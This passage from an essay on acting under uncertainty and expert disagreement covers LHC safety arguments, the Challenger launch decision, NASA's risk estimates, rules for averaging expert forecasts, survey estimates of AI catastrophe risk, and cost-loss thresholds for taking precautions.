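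Giddings and Mangano (2008) dealt with this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They first gave reasons to expect that any microscopic black hole would decay almost at once, by the process Stephen Hawking predicted, and that one that did not decay would keep its charge. Then they supposed that both expectations were wrong. Such black holes could form at the LHC only if space has extra dimensions that make gravity stronger at very short distances. If gravity returns to its ordinary form within about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the life of the solar system to do any damage. If gravity does so only beyond about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. These ranges overlap, so they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano used worst-case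 assumptions wherever they were uncertain, and found "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

Ord and colleagues praised this design because each argument matters only if the ones before it have failed, but they still thought it insufficient. They supposed that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster occurs, P(X given not A) × P(not A), must then stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

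Their case depends on P(X given not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, and they admit that nobody has much idea what it is. When a proof of safety fails, the reader is left with the prior, the probability of disaster without the proof, and people can differ enormously about that. The failure is not itself evidence of danger. Kent thinks the remaining steps of a strangelet disaster would be plausible if strange matter were stable, it formed negatively charged lumps, and the collider could make them.

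Someone who set the safety arguments aside might give each of those three conditions a chance of 1 in 10, or of 1 in 100. If the conditions are independent, the chance of disaster is then 1 in 1,000 or one in a million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety case is flawed, the expected loss is 650 lives at the higher chance of disaster and less than one at the lower. Both are within the limit of 1,000, but if the chance of a flaw were 1 in 1,000, the higher chance of disaster would put the expected loss over the limit. Kent argues for a much stricter standard, in which consistency with official policy on radiation would require a risk of no more than about one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) a year.

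The LHC has since run for years without harm, but this is only weak evidence for either side. If the risk of catastrophe had been one in a million, the Earth would still have had a 99.9999% chance of surviving.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle is a better test because it flew often enough to have a record. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets, learned that the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). They were worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints against hot gas. The coldest O-rings flown until then had been at 53°F (12°C), on a flight a year earlier, and gas had got past some of them and left black soot. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident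 that sealing a joint with cold rubber was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled, but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. According to press reports, he said, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Commission that the quote was out of context, but agreed that he had been making that point.

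NASA also argued that cold might not be the cause, because gas had leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F (24°C) too. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not.

Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and at about 11 p.m. the company told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and it now recommended launching. Nobody passed the objections on to the two most senior officials responsible for the launch. The next morning the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster failed, and all seven people on board died.

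Lund said he changed his mind because he had slipped into trying to prove the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the Commission. Normally Thiokol had to show that it was ready to fly. This reversal matters more than the rudeness of the call because it turned a lack of proof into a reason to launch. In the same way, a motorist who demanded proof that the bridge was down would drive on whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 50%.

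In his remark about April, Mulloy also treated two precautions as one. A permanent rule against launching below 53°F might have delayed the programme for months, but NASA could have waited for a warmer day without adopting such a rule. It had already postponed the launch by a day because of crosswinds. The 24 successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than he supposed. If the risk of losing a shuttle were 1 in 100 per flight, there would still be a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row.

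### Two estimates of the same risk

Some reassuring figures have no calculation behind them. According to Kent, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the scientists' analysis that could have produced such a number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high.

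NASA's managers had a figure with a similarly weak basis, but it was wrong in the other direction. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the lowest. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

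Feynman, a physicist who sat on the Commission, asked what supported the managers' figure. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that the probability of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

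Feynman found the same habit in how NASA officials treated the shuttle's O-rings. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded one ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody fully understood the joint.

Engineers also disagreed with one another about the chance of a main engine failure. Those at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Management again said 1 in 100,000. The basis for each estimate is worth checking before anyone averages figures so far apart.

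NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of exactly two losses would have been about 24%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, that chance would have been about one in 1.1 million. The record therefore supports the engineers' figure over the managers', because exactly two losses were more than 250,000 times as likely under it.

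Even the engineers seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper report of a NASA study that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, including Challenger's last. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give 1 in 12 for the first flight and estimate that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time.

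These later figures benefit from hindsight, since NASA's analysts built their model after both accidents. If the figures are right, the programme was lucky to complete 24 flights before its first loss. The chance of doing so was about 7% using the newspaper's figures and about 12% if the risk stayed at 1 in 12. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. NASA eventually cut the risk almost tenfold.

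Someone who distrusted the managers in 1986 could have used Ord and colleagues' formula with more confidence than anyone can for the LHC, because the record of other rockets offered an estimate of P(X given not A), the chance of losing a flight if the managers' reasoning was unsound. Suppose this person thought the reasoning was 90% likely to be sound, and expected a loss on 1 flight in 50 if it wasn't. The risk would then be about 1 in 500, which is 200 times the managers' estimate. A consultant's study in 1983, which relied more on failure data than an earlier study had, put the risk at about 1 in 35.

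### Whether the argument proves too much

In *Talking About LHC Safety* (2008), the physicist Sean Carroll says that some chances are so low that we choose to take them, and that we do so all the time. He makes fun of the idea that if every reassurance may be flawed, nobody should ever do anything, by imagining invisible aliens who will destroy the Earth unless we switch the LHC on.

Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection about dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely disprove that it would end the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do that, so the world seems just as likely to end if one holds on to it, and the two risks cancel. The same answer works against Carroll's aliens, who might equally object to the LHC, but not against strangelets, because physicists had described how a collider might produce a dangerous one, and leaving the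 machine off would remove that danger. The reply is also weak because it needs the two risks to balance almost exactly, and with all of humanity at stake, even a slight imbalance would matter.

Further checks can make a reassuring estimate more reliable, but they help less if they share a possible mistake. If three independent safety arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in the physics that all three rely on, the chance that they fail together is about 1 in 10,000, and a fourth argument built on the same physics would hardly reduce it. This is why Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication and a "red team" whose job is to show that the danger is real. Kent had asked for such a devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*,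 where he described even a one-in-a-million chance of error as "alarmingly high" when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper may be mistaken. In their example, if there is a 90% chance that one should simply believe the safety report, the estimated chance of catastrophe falls from one in a million to about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

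The motorist's decision depends heavily on what the designer's calculation left out. If he learns that she never considered floods, and the river is in flood, he might raise the chance that her argument fails tonight from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. If it does fail, his estimate returns to the 1.6% that he reached from the man's warning and the ordinary risk of a flooded bridge. His overall credence is then about 0.16%. That makes his expected loss from crossing about 16, which is more than the 5 he would lose by taking the detour, so he should take the detour.

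## Combining expert estimates that differ tenfold

Premise 2 is that disagreement among the experts does not remove the probability of danger. The hardest test of this premise is the case where the motorist can only drive on or turn back. Turning back costs 300 and is worthwhile only if the chance that the bridge is down exceeds 3%, which is between the engineers' estimates.

### Two ways to average

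The simplest way to combine the estimates is to take their arithmetic average, which is 5.5%. The other common method is to take the geometric average of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The engineers' odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, so the result is 1 to √891, or about 1 to 30, a probability of 3.2%.

The expected loss from driving on is then 550 using the arithmetic average and 324 using the geometric average. Both are above 300, so the motorist should turn back whichever average he uses. The choice of average would matter only if the precaution cost between 324 and 550.

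Now suppose the less worried engineer had said 0.01% instead of 1%. The arithmetic average hardly changes, but the geometric average drops to a tenth of what it was. The motorist should now turn back under the arithmetic average but drive on under the geometric one.

| Estimates | Arithmetic average | Geometric average of odds | Expected loss under each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 550 and 324 |
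| 0.01% and 10% | 5.0% | 0.33% | 500 and 33 |
| One in a billion and 10% | 5.0% | 0.001% | 500 and 0.1 |
| 0.01% from nine experts, 10% from one | 1.0% | 0.02% | 101 and 2 |

With two experts, the arithmetic average is always at least half the higher estimate, so one worried expert is enough to keep premise 2 true. The geometric average can make premise 2 false if one expert is very confident that the danger is small. If the motorist combined the engineer's 10% with the bridge designer's one in a billion this way, he would get about one in 95,000, and a walk with a torch would no longer be worthwhile. A lone worried expert has less influence in a large panel under both rules, though the reduction is much smaller with the arithmetic average.

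### What each rule assumes

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post that works through the same pair of estimates, describes a case where the arithmetic average is exactly right. One expert has taken all the evidence into account, the other adds nothing, and the listener has no idea which is which. He then has a 50% chance of facing a 1% risk and a 50% chance of facing a 10% risk, for an overall risk of 5.5%. The average also suits decisions, because expected loss is proportional to probability. The engineers' figures imply expected losses of 100 and 1,000, which average 550, the same expected loss that a 5.5% risk implies.

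The geometric average makes more sense when both experts have considered the whole question and the one with the more extreme estimate probably knows more. A reader who replied to the post simulated experts who all watched the same evidence accumulate, but who each stopped at a random time. Those who watched longest tended to be the most confident, and the geometric average, which gives more weight to confident estimates, predicted better than the arithmetic average.

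Neither average is right if the experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose both engineers had started from a 1 in 1,000 chance and each then learned something different about the bridge. One piece would have multiplied the odds by about 10 and the other by 111. Together they would raise the probability to about 53%, far above either estimate. But both engineers are judging the same report, so he should not combine their figures this way.

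The arithmetic average can also be badly misleading. Another reply to the post imagines ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket will win. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the average is about one in 100 and the ticket looks like a bargain. Another reader agreed that averaging is wrong in this case, but replied that you can't tell from the numbers alone who is mistaken. Suppose the question were instead whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people might say one in 100 million because they considered only the sequence's length, while the tenth might have looked it up and found it in every variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

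The geometric average of two forecasts can depend on how finely the question is divided. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example in which two forecasters agree that there is a 50% chance of no rain, but one thinks light rain is twice as likely as heavy rain and the other thinks the reverse. If the categories are "rain" and "no rain", the geometric average leaves the chance of no rain at 50%. If they are "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain", that chance rises to about 51%. The combined risk of a catastrophe that could happen in several ways would likewise depend on how those ways were grouped, a problem the arithmetic average doesn't have.

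Defenders of the geometric average of the odds usually reply that it has a different kind of consistency, since it gives the same result whether one averages before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose a siren sounds by the river, and both engineers think a siren is ten times more likely if the bridge is down. Their estimates rise to 9% and 53%. The motorist gets 25% whether he averages these new estimates or averages the original ones and then allows for the siren. With the arithmetic average, he gets 31% if the engineers revise first and 37% if he averages first.

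Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that it should matter whether experts' opinions are combined before or after they are updated on new evidence. In one example, Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that a disease will not break out and a 10% chance of a mild outbreak, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When the disease does break out, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these later opinions has no reason to prefer either, but someone who heard the earlier ones should trust Bob more, because he expected an outbreak and Alice did not. Averaging their original opinions and then updating on the outbreak puts the chance that it is severe at 91%.

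The same applies to the siren. The engineer who said 10% had thought it more likely to sound, so averaging first raises that engineer's share of the result from 50% to 64%. Elkin and Pettigrew credit the general rule to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who showed in 1968 that each expert's weight should change in proportion to the probability that expert gave to what then happened. This greatly weakens the theoretical case for the geometric average.

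The practical case for the geometric average is stronger. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared it with the arithmetic average on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by about 1,300 people, and found the geometric average more accurate. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric average had an average squared error of 0.116, against 0.122 for the arithmetic average.

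However, we can learn little from these tests about small chances of catastrophe. Squared error penalises someone who says 1% when the true chance is 5% as much as someone who says 51% when it is 55%. But the first mistake makes the expected loss five times too small, while the second hardly changes it. For a decision about a rare disaster, the arithmetic average therefore seems the better default, unless there is good reason to think the expert with the low estimate knows more.

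### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

The choice of average accounts for most of the surprising result in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by a charitable fund called the Future Fund. The essay is about the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, would escape human control and cause a catastrophe. It uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires several steps to happen in sequence. For instance, people must have strong incentives to build such systems, and a badly behaved system must gain enough power to overcome humanity.

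In the survey for the essay, 42 people estimated the probability of each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Averaging the answers for each step and multiplying the averages gave a risk of 18.7%. The author then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and their geometric mean was 1.6%. The author concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

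The low results arise because a high answer at one step cannot make up for a very low answer at another. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them is 10% instead, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another answer to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%.

The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. An average can mislead on that question, because the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to the chance that there are none. If a coin toss had decided whether the universe would contain ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of none, so an empty sky should not surprise us.

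Critics of the essay objected that its 5,000 results are already probabilities of a catastrophe. If each result is equally likely to be the true risk, the chance of a catastrophe is their arithmetic average, about 9.7%, which is six times the essay's headline figure.

The author defended the approach with an example about a house. An estate agent tells a buyer that the house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Later, a builder in a bar tells the buyer that houses in the area wired by a certain electrician have a 50% chance of fire each year, while the others have a 1% chance. The author argued that the buyer really lives in either a safe house or a very dangerous one, rather than one with a 10% risk, and that each calls for a different response.

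This is true, but it does not change what the buyer should do tonight if he cannot find out who did the wiring. For the two accounts to agree, the chance that Smith wired the house must be about 18%. If the risk of a fire in the coming year is 50% with Smith's wiring and 1% without it, the overall risk is 18% of 50% plus 82% of 1%, or about 10%. Any precaution he has to choose now, such as a year's insurance, is worth the same as it would be if every house in the area had a 10% risk.

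The split matters once time passes or the buyer can learn more. A steady 10% risk each year gives a 41% chance of a fire within five years. With the builder's figures the chance is 22%, because most of the danger lies in a few houses that are likely to burn early. After a year without a fire, the buyer should lower his estimate for the next year from 10% to 6%. He should also be willing to pay an electrician to look at the wiring, which would be pointless if every house were equally risky.

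The same goes for the motorist. If he gives each engineer an even chance of being right, he should turn back and lose 300. If he could find out which engineer was right, he would drive on at 1%, for an expected loss of 100, and turn back at 10%, for a loss of 300. His average loss would then be 200, so finding out is worth up to 100 to him. The objection therefore undermines the essay's headline figure but not its advice to spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk.

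A more practical problem with the 1.6% estimate is that it is lower than the overall risk nearly everyone in the survey gave. The random draws combine different people's answers as though the steps were unrelated, and the geometric average then gives the lowest products a lot of weight. When the author removed extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, the figure rose to about 7%.

### Disagreement between equals

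So far the motorist has had to choose between other people's opinions. If the engineers hear each other's estimates, they face a different problem, because each already has an opinion of their own. Philosophers usually discuss this as a disagreement between "epistemic peers", people with the same evidence and equal ability to judge it.

Elkin and Pettigrew begin with a well-known example from the philosopher David Christensen. Five friends split a restaurant bill, and two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become less confident and treat the two answers as equally likely. Neither may dismiss the other's answer just because his own arithmetic gives a different one, since that arithmetic is what they disagree about. Adam Elga goes further and holds that peers should always give each other's judgements equal weight.

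Thomas Kelly at first defended holding firm. He argued that one peer's belief and the other's denial cancel out, so whoever judged the original evidence correctly may keep their opinion. Kelly later accepted that the disagreement itself can sometimes be strong evidence of a mistake, so how much someone should change their opinion depends on everything they know. Jennifer Lackey gives a case in which someone should not change their opinion at all. If a colleague sincerely denies that two and two make four, the right conclusion is that something is wrong with the colleague.

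Some of the dispute is about whether a body of evidence supports only one reasonable probability. If it does, at least one engineer has misjudged the evidence. If it supports several, 1% and 10% might both be reasonable, and neither engineer would have to change their estimate.

This last possibility is of little help to the motorist, because he has no estimate of his own to hold on to, and learning that both figures are reasonable would not tell him whether to cross. An official who is also an expert might be entitled to hold firm, but that would seldom affect decisions about minor precautions. An engineer who stuck to 1% would still take the detour, but one who stuck to 0.01% would not, since the expected loss from crossing would be 1 and the detour costs 5. If he moved halfway towards a colleague's 10%, the expected loss would rise to about 500. Holding firm therefore threatens premise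 2 only when a person's own estimate is very low, which is when he most needs a reason to think he hasn't made a mistake.

Lackey's example of a disagreement over whether two and two make four does not give us a reason to discount an expert who disagrees about most hazards, because it relies on everyone having overwhelming evidence for the answer. A person who treats a high estimate of some new danger as equally absurd, and concludes that whoever gave it is no longer his peer, is relying on the judgement that the other person disputes.

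### Weighting experts by their record

Testing experts is a less argumentative way to choose between them. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, which engineers have used to assess risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions. The analyst asks each expert about quantities whose true values only the analyst knows. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

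An expert who answers 20 such questions should miss about twice. One who misses eight times is overconfident, and the analyst may give him no weight at all. But an expert could avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke's method multiplies each expert's accuracy score by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The results are used as weights in an average.

If the engineer who said 1% earned three times the weight of the other, the motorist's combined estimate would be 3.25%, and with the weights reversed it would be 7.75%. Both are above 3%, so he should turn back. The test would change his decision only if the engineer who said 1% earned more than 78% of the weight. The method works best when the test questions resemble the real one. Engineers can answer questions about past floods and bridge failures, but there are no past human extinctions on which to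 test experts.

People who have no such scores seem to favor the higher of two conflicting estimates. The economist Kip Viscusi found in 1997 that people given two estimates of an environmental risk tended to put too much weight on the higher one. Someone who hears 1% and 10% and acts as though the chance were 8% is giving the higher figure 78% of the weight. That would be reasonable if he had grounds to think the lower figure came from someone with an interest in reassuring him, but not if he just found the higher one more vivid.

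Professionals react to disagreement too. In 2007 Laure Cabantous asked French actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, to set premiums. They charged least when they knew the probability of a loss, more when a forecast gave it imprecisely, and most when experts disagreed about it. Charging more when experts disagree may be sensible for an insurer. If it prices thousands of houses on the lower estimate and the higher one is right, it has undercharged for all of them, and its losses will not average out.

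### The present estimates for AI

AI is now the leading example of a hazard on which informed people disagree this widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people estimated risks to humanity. Some were specialists in those risks, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about near-term events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. The arithmetic average of the two figures is 1.7% and the geometric average is 1.1%.

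The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the two sides closer. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months, even with incentives to share their best arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Ideal reasoners who started from the same prior and knew each other's estimates would not have continued to disagree. Either the two groups started from very different priors, or they gave little weight to each other's judgement.

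The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, then gathered 22 people from opposite sides of the debate. The concerned group, all of them specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The arithmetic average of those figures is 10%, while taking the geometric average of their odds gives 1.7%, so the choice of rule changes the answer sixfold. But the institute chose these people because they disagreed, so no average of their views represents what experts in general think.

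By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Over four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

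Raiffa's rule could be used to turn this into a weight. If the two groups deserved equal trust beforehand, the Olympiad result alone would raise the specialists' weight to 79%. If each group's extinction estimate stayed the same, the combined estimate would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%.

Two other findings make that step doubtful. The specialists may have done better on AI because specialists tend to expect rapid change, which happened in AI but not in climate technology. Machines captured only 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The climate specialists' median forecast was 0.60 million, further off than the superforecasters' 0.32 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

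The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Giving more weight to people with better records therefore does little to settle the disagreement, at least until the next group of questions resolves in 2030.

In a larger and more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about nearer and less extreme harms. In late 2025 they questioned 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk using the Delphi method, in which experts give their ratings and reasons anonymously, see what the others said, and may then revise. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies continued their existing practices. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as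 deception or weapons design.

"Catastrophe" here meant an outcome such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and a single large hurricane can cause $100 billion of damage. Both thresholds fall far short of extinction, so these figures are compatible with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, and averaging the two would be a mistake. The 24 figures also cannot be added, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under two of them.

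Saeri and colleagues report arithmetic averages across the panel. The margin of roughly 17% to 26% around the 21.5% reflects how precisely the study measured the panel's average. Individual experts' estimates could be much further apart. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes in how they defined the levels of harm could have moved some risks across the 10% line.

When the study's experts assumed that people would take practical measures against the risks, only five of the 24 remained above 10%, though all stayed above 5%. Most of these experts evidently believe that ordinary precautions would help, which an estimate of the danger alone cannot show.

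### What the disagreement turns on

In the survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, respondents who called themselves experts differed from the whole group mainly on whether a misbehaving system would grow powerful enough to overcome humanity, and less on whether anyone would build one. The experts put the chance of a system growing that powerful at 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group. Replacing only that answer in the whole group's estimate with the experts' answer raises the overall risk from 18.7% to about 25%, more than half of the way to the experts' 29.6%.

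The 22 people whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together disagreed much less about the next thousand years. Over that period, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm, which could mean extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery. Many sceptics evidently expect dangerous systems to arrive later or to take effect more slowly. But near-term evidence may not bring the groups together. They looked for the questions that would be settled by 2030 and would affect their views most. They expected the answer to one of the best of these questions to narrow a gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point.

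The choice of experts also affects the figures. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* points out that people who find AI alarming are more likely to spend years studying its dangers. The average among specialists may therefore be too high even if each reasons carefully. Superforecasters' estimates may be too low, because they earned their reputation on questions about the near future, where assuming that little will change is often a good strategy. That assumption has recently led them to make poor forecasts about AI.

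Some people see the disagreement as a reason to worry, since nobody would be arguing if the technology were clearly safe. Others see it as a reason to ignore all the estimates. If one expert's figure is ten times another's, at least one must be wrong by a factor of three or more, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Disagreement among experts is evidence of danger only if they disagree more often about real dangers than about imaginary ones, and there is little sign that they do. NASA's engineers and managers gave estimates of the space shuttle's risk of failure that differed a thousandfold, and the engineers were closer to the truth. Physicists and their critics also disagreed about whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, and the collider has done no harm. People tend to disagree about anything new because they have no track record to work from.

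The disagreement also doesn't justify treating the risk as negligible. To put the chance of extinction from AI below 0.1%, someone would have to think the specialists' 3% estimate has less than about a one in thirty chance of being right, even if he assumes there is no danger at all when they are wrong. He would need strong grounds for trusting them so little, and the tournament's results so far do not provide any. In that sense premise 2 holds for AI. But whether to take a measure that is worth taking at 3% and not at 0.4% still depends on which group is right, just as the decision to turn back depended on which engineer the motorist believed.

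## How the stakes set the probability at which to act

Premise 3 is that the loss is far greater than the cost of precaution. Premise 4 is that a precaution is worth taking when the expected loss it averts exceeds its cost. Together they give a probability above which the motorist should take a precaution, and that probability differs from one precaution to another.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the bridge is down, L the loss, and C the cost of a precaution that removes the danger completely. Driving on has an expected loss of p × L, while the precaution costs C whether or not the bridge is down. The motorist should therefore take the precaution when p × L is greater than C, which is to say when

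p > C/L

The action threshold is C/L, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss. With a loss of 10,000, the threshold is 0.01% for a precaution that costs 1 and 0.05% for the detour, which costs 5. Even the lower of the engineers' estimates, 1%, is far above both thresholds, so their disagreement doesn't affect either choice.

Suppose the other bridge is closed, and turning back would cost him 400 because he would lose the deposit on a room as well as the job. The threshold for turning back is then 4%, and the engineers' estimates lead to different decisions. Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the question, because the arithmetic average, 5.5%, is above the threshold and the geometric average, 3.2%, is below it.

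The loss here is 25 times the cost of turning back, which most people would call "far greater", yet at a probability of 1% he should still drive on. Premise 3 is therefore too vague to support a decision by itself. At 1%, the loss has to be more than 100 times the cost to justify turning back.

Weather forecasters call C/L the cost-loss ratio. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather forecasting system, traces the cost-loss model to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies it to protecting roads against ice. The same forecast can rightly lead people to opposite decisions. In an example from *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), the chance of rain is 10%, so people whose ratio is below 10% should take precautions and everyone else should not.

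This comparison uses the forecast as given, but the motorist has to decide how far to trust a figure before he compares it with C/L.

Doctors use a similar rule. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their model in terms of expected utility. Let p be the probability of disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is better when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H, so the threshold is H/(H + B). For the motorist, H is C and B is L − C, which gives C/L again. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with a suspicious patch on the lung. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable, but with the lung patch they want to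 be almost certain of the diagnosis before they start chemotherapy.

Many precautions remove only part of the danger. If a precaution removes a share r of the risk, an expected loss of (1 − r) × p × L remains, and the precaution is worthwhile when

p > C/(rL)

*Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives a more general version, p > C/(L + C − M), where M is the person's total loss if he takes the precaution and disaster strikes anyway. Setting M to C + (1 − r)L gives the formula above.

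Doubt about whether a precaution works therefore matters as much as doubt about the danger. If a measure has a one in ten chance of working and otherwise does nothing, r is 0.1 and the threshold is ten times higher than if it were certain to work. A measure that cost the motorist 400 and removed 4% of the risk would have a threshold of 100%, so it would not be worth taking even if he were certain the bridge was down.

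### Looking before deciding

Suppose the night is clear and the motorist can find out for certain whether the bridge is down by walking ahead with a torch, at a cost of 1. He then has to turn back only if it is down. He should look whether the probability of that is 1% or 10%. At 1%, looking has an expected cost of 5 (1 for the walk, plus 1% of the 400 for turning back), compared with 100 for driving on. At 10%, it has an expected cost of 41, compared with 400 for turning back without looking.

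The information is worth up to 96 to him at a probability of 1% and up to 360 at 10%. It is worth the most, up to 384, at 4%, where he would otherwise be indifferent between the two courses. If he could look only by hiring a boat for 200, he should hire it if the probability were between about 2% and 50%. At that price the engineers would disagree about whether to check, although they agree when checking is cheap.

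In mist, the check can be wrong. Suppose that if there was a gap, he would see it nine times out of ten, and that if the bridge was sound, he would mistake a shadow for a gap one time in ten. Seeing a gap then multiplies the odds that the bridge is down by 9, and not seeing one divides them by 9. If his credence that the bridge is down starts at 1%, seeing a gap raises it to about 8%, and he should turn back. If he sees no gap, it drops to about 0.1%, and he should drive on.

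If he starts at 0.1%, seeing a gap raises his credence only to 0.9%, and he should drive on either way. If he starts at 30%, seeing no gap lowers it only to 4.5%, and he should turn back either way. The walk is pointless in both cases because no result would change what he does. With these figures, the walk is worth taking if his starting credence is between about 0.5% and 27%.

Doctors face this problem whenever they order an imperfect test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how Pauker and Kassirer split the single treatment threshold into two. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. If it is above the upper threshold, the doctor treats without waiting for a test. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that the treatment threshold is lower for a severely ill patient,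 because withholding treatment could do more harm.

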